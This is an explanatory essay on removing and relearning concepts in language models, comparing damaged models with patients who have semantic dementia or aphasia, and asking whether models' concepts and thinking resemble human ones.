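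e′ = e − δ Σ yᵢzᵢ

where the sum covers the selected directions zᵢ and yᵢ is how much of each the embedding contains. Suppose the embedding of "wand" contains 3 units of a wizardry direction and 1 unit of a direction for sticks. With δ = 1, EMBER removes the wizardry and leaves the stick. With δ = 2, the embedding ends up with −3 units of wizardry. The researchers found that values above 1 often worked better, so the edit can push a word away from the concept rather than make it neutral.

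EMBER alone changed the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept and reduced Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice accuracy on 18 concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%. Random noise in the same embeddings reduced it only to 76.9%. This shows that the model depends on something specific in those embeddings, but not that they contain the knowledge itself. Later layers could store the knowledge about Hogwarts, for example, and need the embeddings to retrieve it.

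The researchers also combined EMBER with methods that edit the MLPs, then retrained the models on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. With representation misdirection, Llama's accuracy before retraining was nearly the same with or without EMBER (22.2% or 22.8%). After retraining, it was 47% with EMBER and 70% without. With CRISP, the method that suppresses features, EMBER lowered accuracy after retraining from 76% to 52%. The lowest accuracy after retraining for any combination was 35%, which is above chance.

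These paragraphs were about the erased concept, so the models could have learned some of the answers from them. EMBER may also have done better partly because altered embeddings make a concept harder to relearn, as the distilled networks' structure did. On open-ended questions, Gemma kept more knowledge of the erased concepts with EMBER added to CRISP (10.1%) than with CRISP alone (2.1%), but it also kept much more knowledge of similar subjects.

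The edits separated some concepts that share a word. After one of the combinations removed HARRY POTTER, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but responded to a question about the main character in Harry Potter with a request for context. The separation was less clean for VALENTINE'S DAY. With that concept removed, Llama could describe the scent of a rose but started repeating itself when prompted to suggest a romantic film.

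### When suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that complete removal may be more than safety requires, since making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient. A company that wants its chatbot to stop quoting a novel may be satisfied with suppression, because people who use the chatbot through a website can't retrain it. Thaker and colleagues also accept that filters can work well in practice. But it is difficult to know how hard the information is to reach, because researchers can test only some of the prompts that people might try, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model further.

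Suppressing a concept is less useful than removing it for studying how concepts relate. To find out how a model's WIZARD depends on HARRY POTTER, researchers need a model without HARRY POTTER. If HARRY POTTER is suppressed but still in the weights, it may still affect what the model says about wizards, even though the model can no longer name Hogwarts. An unchanged WIZARD would then be poor evidence that the two concepts are independent.

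### Located features as a lower bound

Incomplete removal also limits what researchers can infer from finding a concept inside a model. Hong and colleagues searched only for MLP vectors with one clear theme in the middle and upper layers, which left out attention, the embeddings and any vector that mixes several concepts. Destroying a vector they had found affected the model's answers, but enough of the original answers survived to suggest that other parts of the model also contributed to them. EMBER's results suggest that the embeddings are one such part, but EMBER leaves the output table unchanged in models that have a separate one.

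A list of located features may therefore leave out some of the places where a model holds a concept. It may also include features that serve other concepts, as Gemma's nuclear features did. Researchers can test whether the list is complete by removing everything on it and retraining the model on unrelated material. If the concept returns, they missed something. If it doesn't, they may have found everything, or the retraining may have failed to reach what was left.

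## Losing and regaining concepts in people and in models

Training on unrelated material can bring back a concept that a language model seemed to have lost. People sometimes regain lost knowledge too, and some diseases make them lose it in a predictable order. If a model's concepts are like human ones, damaging the model might remove them in the same order.

### What people lose first

Semantic dementia is a progressive disease that destroys tissue at the front of both temporal lobes. Patients lose their knowledge of what things are, while their perception, grammar and day-to-day memory stay close to normal until late in the disease. According to *The meaning of ‘life’ and other abstract words*, they first have trouble telling similar things apart and eventually can't recognise even the broad category something belongs to. A patient might call a Dalmatian "dog" and later "animal", or still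 know that a camel has a mouth but not that it has a hump.

Patients have most difficulty with unfamiliar things, atypical things and specific names. Atypical things are often also unfamiliar, so Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, designed tests that separate familiarity from typicality. One set has 16 groups of three equally familiar things that differ in typicality. Another has 22 pairs of specific things that differ in familiarity, such as cheddar and brie. Fifteen patients with semantic dementia took part, though not in every task, along with 12 healthy people.

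Healthy people named pictures of atypical items better than typical ones, whereas the patients named them worse. In a second task, participants sorted animals into land, water and air creatures, and sorted plants and manmade objects into kinds. The patients correctly sorted 91% of the more typical items but only 64% of the atypical ones, compared with 98% of the atypical ones for healthy people. These figures exclude items that the healthy participants disagreed about, such as penguins. An item's familiarity affected naming but not sorting.

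Not all brain damage produces this pattern. The study also included ten people whose understanding of words and pictures had suffered after a stroke, and typicality made no difference to how well they named pictures. The order of loss in semantic dementia is therefore specific enough to be a useful test for models.

### A small network with similar symptoms

In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (2004), Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues tried to explain this order with a connectionist model, a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. One layer of units represents visual features, such as "is round", and another represents names and facts, such as "goose" and "can fly". A semantic layer sits between them, and its units have no assigned meaning. In training, the network receives an object's appearance and has to produce its name and description, or the reverse.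 It learns to represent objects with similar properties by similar patterns of activity in the semantic layer.

To imitate the disease, the researchers removed a growing share of the connections into and out of the semantic layer. If this shifts the pattern for a robin slightly, so that it resembles the pattern for a sparrow, the network will get the name wrong but still produce "has wings", which is also true of sparrows. The pattern has to shift much further before the network confuses a robin with a car. The damaged network therefore loses specific knowledge first. When it fails to name something correctly, it may produce the name of a related thing, an overly general name or no name at all. McClelland, Rogers and colleagues point out in *Semantic Cognition* that children's concepts develop in the opposite direction, from broad distinctions to finer ones.

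Relearning, as well as damage, may explain why patients with semantic dementia lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. In *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025) used a simpler network whose outputs vary smoothly, without a threshold for giving an answer. After they deleted units from its middle layer, its error was 58% of an untrained network's for the most general features and 80% for the most specific. When they retrained the network after each deletion, its error was 0% and 62.5% of the untrained network's. They conclude that patients lose specific knowledge first because they keep relearning as the disease progresses. But the error was lower for general features even without retraining, so relearning may only strengthen an order that damage already produces.

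### When living things are hardest

Some brain injuries affect knowledge of one category much more than another. In 1984, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four people with worse knowledge of living things than of manmade objects after herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection. A year earlier, Warrington and another colleague had reported a patient with the opposite pattern. *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things* (Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers, 2007) cites at least 125 cases of such category-specific deficits since 1984. They are rare in semantic dementia, where only one of 30 patients tested with suitable controls had particular trouble with living things.

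One explanation is that evolution gave the brain separate systems for living and non-living things. Another is that knowledge of animals depends more on how they look, and knowledge of tools more on how people use them. Lambon Ralph and colleagues propose a third, that the kind of damage matters. Semantic dementia and encephalitis affect largely the same brain areas, so the researchers damaged the same connections in a version of the 2004 network in two ways. They removed connections to imitate semantic dementia and added random amounts to the weights to imitate encephalitis. Removing connections impaired knowledge of both categories, while the random changes affected living things more.

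This is probably because different kinds of animal have more in common than different kinds of manmade object. Suppose BIRD and DOG are 2 units apart in the semantic layer, and CAR and BOAT are 8 apart. A random shift of 1.5 can move a particular bird closer to DOG, but a car shifted by the same amount is still closest to CAR. Removing connections, by contrast, mainly weakens the signal. In this network, a name unit with no input settles at an activity of 0.12, and the network gives a name only if that name's unit exceeds 0.5, so it fails to name animals and manmade objects alike.

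The researchers then tested seven patients with each disease, and the results confirmed three predictions from the network. The groups were small, but the work shows that the same concepts can break down in different ways. A mismatch between a damaged model and a patient might therefore come from different kinds of damage rather than different concepts.

### Learning something again

People often relearn something faster than they learned it the first time, even if they can't remember any of it. Psychologists measure this as

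savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

In experiments published in 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned them. He measured the savings, or the share of the original learning time he no longer needed. If a list takes ten minutes to learn and seven to relearn, the savings are 30%. His savings were about a third after a day and about a fifth after a month, so he had retained something of the lists, though the measure doesn't show what. Jarvis and colleagues note that studies have found relearning after sudden injuries such as strokes, but little support for it in semantic dementia.

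To measure savings in a model, researchers need to know how much training the model needed to reach a given level the first time and how much it needs to reach that level again.

### Pruning the neurons for place names

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied the recovery of removed concepts in three small models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2). They fine-tuned each model to find names in news text and label them as people, places, organisations or other names. They then chose to remove the concept of place names.

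To find neurons for this concept, they ranked all the neurons by the difference between their average activation on place names and on other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero. After this pruning, they retrained the models on the naming task and ranked the neurons again to see which now responded most to places.

They measured performance with the F1 score. If *P* is the share of the model's labels that are correct and *R* is the share of the names in the text that it finds, then

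F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

After pruning, DistilBERT had a precision of 0.019 and a recall of 0.147, which gives an F1 of 0.034. These scores are for all kinds of names combined.

| Model and neurons removed | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 passes through the data | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
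| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained most of its performance within two passes of retraining. The concept also moved between layers. The last layer's share of the neurons that responded most to place names fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. The figures after retraining are adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from the last layer to the one before it, while in GPT-2 the concept spread more evenly across layers.

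Lo and colleagues also found that the concept tended to return in neurons that had already responded to something similar. One neuron in DistilBERT had responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes, the words it responded to most included "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" alongside "Bronze" and "Egyptian". The researchers suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but warn that the relationship between what a neuron represented before and how strongly it relearned the concept isn't clear.

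The study shows that pruned models can recover, but it provides less evidence about whether they lose and regain the concept of a place. Removing half the neurons in DistilBERT lowered its score by 96% for all names and 95% for place names, so the damage was not specific to places. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more harm than removing those the researchers had selected. The retraining data also contained thousands of labelled place names, so the models could simply have relearned the task.

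The experiment also does not show savings. DistilBERT first reached 0.937 after three passes, but after pruning it was still slightly below that score after eight more. DistilGPT2 exceeded its original score, but by then it had received much more training. A clearer test would retrain the pruned model alongside a model that lacked the same neurons but had never learned the task.

### Why recovery is weak evidence

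Lo and colleagues call this recovery neuroplasticity, which normally means the brain's ability to reorganise itself. The term is a reasonable description because in both cases the remaining parts take over some of the work of the lost ones. But the recovery is weak evidence that a model has a human-like mind, because very different networks also recover. Lo and colleagues cite image-recognition networks that do so after researchers remove parts at random.

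A network that spreads its knowledge over many weights can recover from damage without having human-like concepts, because some of the knowledge survives and training adjusts the remaining weights to reduce the errors. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which removing most of a model's attention heads made little difference, while damage to a few critical neurons could reduce its output to repetitive noise. The pattern of errors after damage should therefore be more informative than whether the model recovers.

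### Imitating aphasia

Most studies that compare damaged language models with patients concern aphasia, a loss of language abilities that often follows a stroke. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, compared LLaVA 1.6, a model that can describe pictures, with 278 people with aphasia. They added random noise to one layer of the model's language component at a time, varying the share of units affected and the amount of noise. They sorted the model's answers into seven categories, including correct names, words with a related meaning ("corn" for peas), words that sound similar and invented words ("sassd" for tractor).

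For 97.8% of the patients, the researchers found a damaged version of the model that produced about the same number of answers in at least six of the seven categories. Matches were easier to find because they could choose the best one for each patient from 200,000 runs. When they instead picked five settings at random, patients matched at least one of them 34.9% of the time, compared with 25.8% for artificial results that kept the range of each category but not the relationships between categories. Those relationships therefore made a match only moderately more likely.

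The model also rarely replaced a word with one that sounds similar. Such errors made up at most 8.4% of its answers, at the most susceptible layer, compared with about 38% for the patients who mainly make them. Training on written text would do little to make a model organise words by sound. The comparison used only the number of errors, so a patient and a model could match perfectly even if they made errors on different pictures.

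The effects of damage also depend on its location. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) claims that damaging selected parts of a model can reproduce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that damaging parts linked with one of these aphasias causes a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than random damage of the same size.

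Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, are more sceptical. They set between a quarter and all of the weights in one table to zero, in five models with about a billion weights each. They then used Google's Gemini to label symptoms in the models' answers and in 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia. The same symptoms appeared in both, but in different proportions. Repetitive loops occurred in 43.4% of the models' answers and 10.9% of the human texts. The meaning was unclear in 14.4% of the models' answers and 45.2% of the human texts. In a smaller sample that speech therapists labelled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

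Some of the difference may come from the method. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops, and the researchers didn't match the severity of the models' damage to the patients'. Still, Roll and colleagues have good reason to reject the idea that any damaged language system will develop human-like aphasia. None of these studies tests whether particular concepts disappear in the same order in models as in people.

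### Which answers disappear first

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, come closest to such a test. They damaged eight models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or setting some of them to zero. The other three are methods that developers use to make models smaller, either by removing weights or by storing them less precisely. The researchers tested the models on 16 tasks with short answers and described the decline as

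c = exp(−n·h)

where *c* is the share of the model's original ability that remains, after a correction for guessing, *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is how fragile the task is. When a task with *n* = 1 has fallen to 50%, a task with *n* = 2 has fallen to 25%.

Tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 within a model. The three compression methods produced a similar order (0.875). The order depended partly on how strongly the undamaged model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. However, the order under one compression method differed between models, and longer tasks such as writing code didn't keep a consistent place in the order.

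Within a task, rare answers tended to disappear before common ones. When the models named capital cities, answers tended to survive longer if the country and its capital appeared together more often in a large collection of text (a median correlation of 0.42). The correlation was only 0.08 for codes that the model could copy from the prompt. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it gave a more common city than the right one in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

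Models also lost the ability to produce an answer before the ability to choose it from a list. Patients with semantic dementia similarly tend to lose names before the ability to match a name to a picture. The result for models is less secure, because when the researchers changed the correction for guessing, it held in only five of the eight models, fewer than the seven they had set as the standard.

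Wang and Bagci claim that models and patients with semantic dementia lose knowledge in a similar order, not that the losses have a similar cause. Even the similarity in order is partial. Their results on rare answers correspond to the effect of familiarity in patients, but patients also have more trouble with atypical things than with equally familiar typical ones, and they lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. The main experiments don't test either of these effects. Familiarity is also the least distinctive of the three, since almost any system that learns from examples will learn the things it sees often better than the things it sees rarely.

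A stronger result would be that models and patients lose the same items in the same order. Researchers could damage a model gradually and ask it to name and sort the items that Rogers, Patterson and colleagues used. They would then check whether the items that survive longest in the model also survive longest in patients, after controlling for word frequency and the undamaged model's confidence. The agreement between two groups of patients would show how close a match to expect at best. Researchers could also retrain the damaged model on other material and test whether the items that patients keep longest return first.

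Lambon Ralph and colleagues' network suggests a more demanding test. Adding noise to a model's weights should impair its knowledge of animals more than its knowledge of tools, while removing weights should impair both about equally. Wang and Bagci applied both kinds of damage to the same models, so this test would need new questions, not new methods. But a network that had learned only 60 objects also shows this pattern. If a language model showed it too, it would most likely be because the model had learned that animals share many properties. That would be evidence of human-like structure, but not of a human-like mind.

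## What it would take for a model to think like a person

A model may represent animals as having a lot in common without thinking about them the way a person does. The philosopher Chandra Sripada believes that the likeness between models and people goes beyond shared structure. On Mindscape, he called language models our "cognitive cousins", meaning that they process information in the same basic ways we do. His view is close to the "same processes" reading of the claim, the strongest of the three.

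### The case for likeness

Sripada starts with oddities in human behaviour. People stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell", because they take "raced" to be the main verb until the last word shows that someone raced the horse. People quickly spot a green L among red Ls, but to find it among red Ls and green Ts they have to check the letters one by one. According to Sripada, language models have trouble with the same kinds of sentence, and models that process images show the same difference between the two searches.

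Sripada's main example is the theory that people have two ways of thinking. Fast thinking is automatic and comes from long practice, as when someone recognises a famous face. Slow thinking takes effort but can handle new problems, such as multiplying large numbers. He matches fast thinking with what a model has stored in its weights, and slow thinking with its use of the prompt and of written reasoning.

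His lab tested this on Gemma 2B, a small model, with a version of the Stroop task, in which people have to suppress an automatic response. Given the prompt "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", the model habitually continues with "red". The researchers added a rule that swaps red and blue. They found some causal pathways that carry the habit and others that carry the rule. A very long rule made the model worse at overriding its habit but did not affect cases where habit and rule don't conflict, as one would expect in people.

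The model had no training beyond predicting text, and it probably didn't copy these effects from descriptions of the Stroop task. But the effects may not be specific to minds like ours, because any system with a strong habit should do worse when an instruction conflicts with that habit, and worse still when the instruction is hard to follow. The separate pathways are more interesting, though Sripada's lab hadn't yet published the study when he described it.

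Sripada also sees a likeness between the architecture of transformers and that of the human mind. Cognitive scientists have often modelled the mind as a production system, which has a record of the current situation and many if-then rules that act on it. A tea-making robot might have the rule "if the water is cold, boil it", so it would cope even if someone had filled the kettle with ice cubes. In a transformer, the residual stream serves as the record. Attention heads work like graded rules, since the better a key matches a query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds.

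This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. As Sripada points out, production systems can compute anything a computer can, so two systems could both be described as production systems and have little else in common. Engineers also built the residual stream into the transformer, so models don't discover it by learning from text. Sripada thinks the engineers reinvented an idea from psychology without knowing it. But his co-author Richard Lewis told Sutton that many of the core ideas behind these systems came from cognitive science. If so, some of the likeness exists because engineers borrowed from that field.

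Sripada estimates that a child needs about 100 million tokens to become fluent, whereas a model needs 100 to 300 billion, and he calls this difference an embarrassment for his position. He replies that a mind can acquire its contents inefficiently and still end up with much the same contents. He thereby gives a fair defence of the claim that models and people end up with similar concepts, but concedes that they learn them differently. *The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026) cites researchers who consider language models poor models of human cognition because of this difference and because they have perfect short-term memory.

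Ellie Pavlick of Brown University co-wrote the study in which Gemma 7B predicted how people learn the meaning of "wudsy". The study supports a more modest use of models in psychology, one that doesn't require them to think like people. If a network without built-in logical operators can reproduce human learning curves, such operators aren't necessary to produce the curves, so the curves are no longer good evidence that people have the operators built in.

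The Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 163 Ellie Pavlick* opens with the point that whether models can learn meaning from text depends on how you define meaning. They definitely can under some definitions and definitely can't under others. The disagreement over LEMON shows that the same is true of concepts.

### Doubts about understanding

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, defines understanding as being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation. She thinks people can do this because their concepts are mental models, which let them infer causes and predict the results of actions. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a test in which she and Martha Lewis asked people and several GPT models what ijkl changes to if abcd changes to abce. People and models both tend to answer ijkm.

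The researchers then changed the alphabet, for example by swapping b and u. In this alphabet, b comes after t, so qrst should change to qrsb. Someone who ignored the swap would answer qrsu. People still did well on such problems, but all the GPT models did worse than before.

This is good evidence that those models relied on the familiar alphabet, but it dates from early 2024. A newer model that writes out its reasoning could copy the new alphabet and count along it, which is also how many people would solve the problem. An advantage of Mitchell's definition is that such progress would count. She claims only that models so far fail in situations too unlike their training, not that machines can never understand.

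The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) recommends testing models with methods scientists developed to study animals, infants and people with brain injuries. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these differences may show that earlier research overlooked something essential to having a concept.

A single failure is a poor guide to whether a model thinks like a person. Sean Carroll, the host of Mindscape, gave the example of someone who lives 500 feet from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there to get the car washed. He said that models' answer is to walk, which would leave the car at home. Sripada said he had been about to give the same answer.

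### Knowing the definition but not the concept

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked more systematically for mistakes that people wouldn't make. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the wrong number of syllables. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can use the concept.

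To state this precisely, let *f* be a learner's way of deciding what counts as a haiku, f\* the correct way, and F the set of ways that people actually use. A small set of questions *S* is a keystone if, for every *f* in F,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

Nobody who misunderstands haikus could answer every question in *S* correctly, but a model might if its *f* isn't one that people use. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only façades.

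"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a correct definition as a sign that a person understands a concept, and tests whether the same holds for models. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. On average, they failed 40% of both the generation and the editing tasks for concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write one, and then seemed to recognise that its own lines didn't rhyme.

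The models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

A model's concept might be consistent but slightly wrong, or the model might have conflicting versions of it. To find out which, the researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether what they had written was an example. In another test, models that had correctly answered an MMLU question wrote related questions, answered them and graded their own answers. The table shows the rates, without the doubling, at which some of the models made mistakes or disagreed with themselves.

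| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Disagreed about own examples | Disagreed about own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.5% | 33% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reason at length before they answer, and they were almost always consistent about their own examples. Yet R1 made about as many mistakes as the other models when it used the concepts. This pattern looks more like a consistent misunderstanding, which people also have, than like the conflicting concepts of GPT-4o. But both models' judgments often contradicted their own answers to the MMLU-style questions (last column), which complicates this interpretation.

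Mancoridis and colleagues describe the results of that last test as a lower bound on potemkin understanding. They reason that a disagreement always means there was a mistake in the answer or the grading, and that some mistakes go undetected because the answer and the grade agree. But a mistake could come from a slip in arithmetic or a badly worded question rather than a misunderstanding of the concept. They also report the doubled average of 0.62. Doubling assumes that the model was guessing and that half its guesses happened to be right, so only the undoubled figure of 0.31 could be a lower bound.

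The study's main weakness is that it didn't give the tasks to people. Instead, it relies on examples of mistakes that the researchers judged no person who understood the concept would make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. This is a strong objection, especially for the generation tasks, since many people can explain what a sonnet is but can't write one.

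The researchers anticipated part of this objection and tried a stricter keystone, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition. This helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that gets each question right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with models newer than o3-mini and R1, which date from early 2025. A useful repeat would give the same tasks to current models and to people who had just defined the concepts correctly. If people also failed a third of the tasks, the models' failures would be weak evidence about whether models have human-like concepts.

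### Several mechanisms at once

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) suggests that whether models understand is too simple a question, because one model can use very different mechanisms for different tasks, or several for the same task. The paper distinguishes three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of a thing to one internal feature. It understands the state of the world if it links these features to represent facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player. It has principled understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule that produces them, like a child who stops memorising sums and learns to add.

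Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When researchers at Anthropic fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. So the feature affects what the model writes, but that value is far outside normal operation, and the result doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

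Beckmann and Queloz also consider whether a feature can represent something incorrectly, since a concept can be used correctly or incorrectly. On one philosophical account, a state represents bridges if a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. Training is a kind of selection, because it keeps changes that improve prediction. On this account, it would be an error for a bridge feature to become active for a tunnel.

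A model that has principled understanding of something may also use memorised text and crude rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz see this parallel use of different mechanisms as a difference between models and people. It would help explain potemkins, since a model could take a definition from memorised text and use another mechanism to write an example. However, people also use prototypes, exemplars and theories for the same category, so a mixture isn't inhuman in itself. The difference may be that people are better at noticing when one way of thinking contradicts another.

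Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reject the common argument that models only predict tokens because training rewards them for predicting tokens. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. By the same reasoning, people could do nothing but reproduce, because that is what evolution rewards.

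They are equally cautious about good performance, since a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. It can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They recommend new, carefully controlled test items and causal experiments on the model's internal workings. In one such experiment, erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

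In an earlier paper, Millière and Buckner adopt a standard definition on which *X* directly causes *Y* if some change to *X* would change *Y* while everything else stayed the same. Erasure experiments rarely meet this condition fully because they tend to damage related concepts too, so their controls are very important.

### From similar structure to similar process

Marr's three levels (the task a system performs, the representations and steps it uses, and its physical parts) help explain why similar concepts don't imply similar thinking. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models are hard to understand for much the same reasons as minds, so methods from cognitive science should help with both.

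Similarity comparisons concern representations, which belong to the middle level. We can't infer from human-like similarities that a model also uses human-like steps, because two systems can have identical representations and give identical answers by different steps.

Suppose both represent a robin as (4, 0), a sparrow as (4, 2) and a penguin as (1, 4). One system stores only their average, (3, 2), as a prototype. To rate a razorbill at (1, 3), it multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, which gives 1·3 + 3·2 = 9. The other system stores all three birds as exemplars. It compares the razorbill with each in the same way, gets 4, 10 and 13, and averages them, which also gives 9. The two ratings will be the same for any animal *x*, because

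x · (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3 = (x·e₁ + x·e₂ + x·e₃)/3

Representational similarity analysis would find no difference between these systems, and neither would a typicality test. Damage would. If the second system loses its penguin, its rating for the razorbill falls to 7, but the first has no separate penguin to lose. (Psychologists can distinguish the two accounts in people without damage because exemplar theories usually assume that similarity falls off steeply with distance, and the equation then no longer holds.)

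Evidence about process therefore has to come from what changes a system's behaviour. A convincing case would start with a psychological theory that specifies the steps people use for some task. The model should make mistakes on the same items as people, and the same manipulations, such as a longer rule or less practice, should affect both in the same way. Researchers should also be able to find the proposed steps inside the model and, by altering them, change its answers as the theory predicts. Sripada's crayon experiment is a good template because it combines task manipulations with a search for causal pathways. The experiment would be stronger if it also ruled out a theory that doesn't apply to people.

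### Do models converge on reality?

Sripada explains the likeness between models and people with an idea from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins. They argue that hard problems have fewer solutions than easy ones, so systems that solve hard problems tend to resemble each other. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reasons that a feature of human cognition is probably a general principle of intelligence if it also emerges in systems that developed under different pressures. Its results suggest that modularity is one such feature.

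*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. It suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality. On this hypothesis, a model trained on photographs of birds and a model trained on sentences about birds end up with similar representations because the photographs and sentences reflect the same birds.

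One way to test this is to find an item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many are on both lists. If the two lists for "robin" share seven items, the overlap is 0.7. With 1,000 other items to choose from, the overlap expected by chance is 0.01. Other measures compare the models' whole geometry, including the distances between items that are far apart.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) questioned whether rising scores show convergence. Larger models can get higher scores by chance, partly because researchers often combine results from many layers. If they report the best match between any two layers, a pair of 12-layer models has 144 chances to score well by luck, and a pair of 48-layer models has 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled data.

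According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the link between model size and similarity for measures of overall geometry, but not for neighbour overlap. Larger models still had more neighbours in common, but the distances between items were not more alike. Two models could therefore both place the sparrow and the thrush among a robin's neighbours, but at different distances from it.

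Researchers still disagree about whether models are converging. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that applying the correction to the maximum over layers can itself remove a trend, so models may still be converging in their overall geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests the more modest reading that models converge on the statistics behind their data, and warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation.

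*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains also share this representation of reality, larger and more capable models should match brain activity better. However, models' similarity to the brain's language network levels off early, which counts against a simple version of this prediction.

### The training text as a rival explanation

Even if models do become more like people, they may not have discovered anything about minds or the world. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may resemble people the way one pupil's answer matches another's because it was copied. Since they didn't develop independently of human minds, the argument from different pressures is much weaker for them than it would be for an animal such as an octopus.

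Vision models are a partial answer to this objection, since photographs aren't descriptions. But people choose what to photograph, and many vision models learn from captions or labels that people wrote. Agreement between vision and language models could therefore partly reflect what people find worth photographing and describing.

The simplest form of copying is memorising test answers. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that GPT-4 had seen solutions to some problems from a programming contest and did much worse on problems it hadn't seen. New test items can rule out memorisation, but not a subtler form of copying, in which the model picks up human judgments from the way people write. If people write "birds such as robins" more often than "birds such as penguins", a model can learn that robins are more typical without comparing the properties of any birds.

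Cases where people are wrong can help separate what a model has learned about the world from what it has learned about people. Mosquitoes kill far more people than sharks do, but sharks probably seem more dangerous to most people. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-70B's ordering of animals by danger was close to people's ratings. If the model's ordering matches people's fears even where they differ from the number of deaths, then on this point it has learned more about people than about animals. The test is imperfect because people may be rating how dangerous it is to meet one animal, and the model was trained on statistics as well as scary stories.

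Controlling the training text would be a more direct test. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers trained models only on sentences where the subject is next to its verb. The models still matched verbs to subjects correctly in new sentences where many words separated the two, so they can't simply have copied the pattern from examples.

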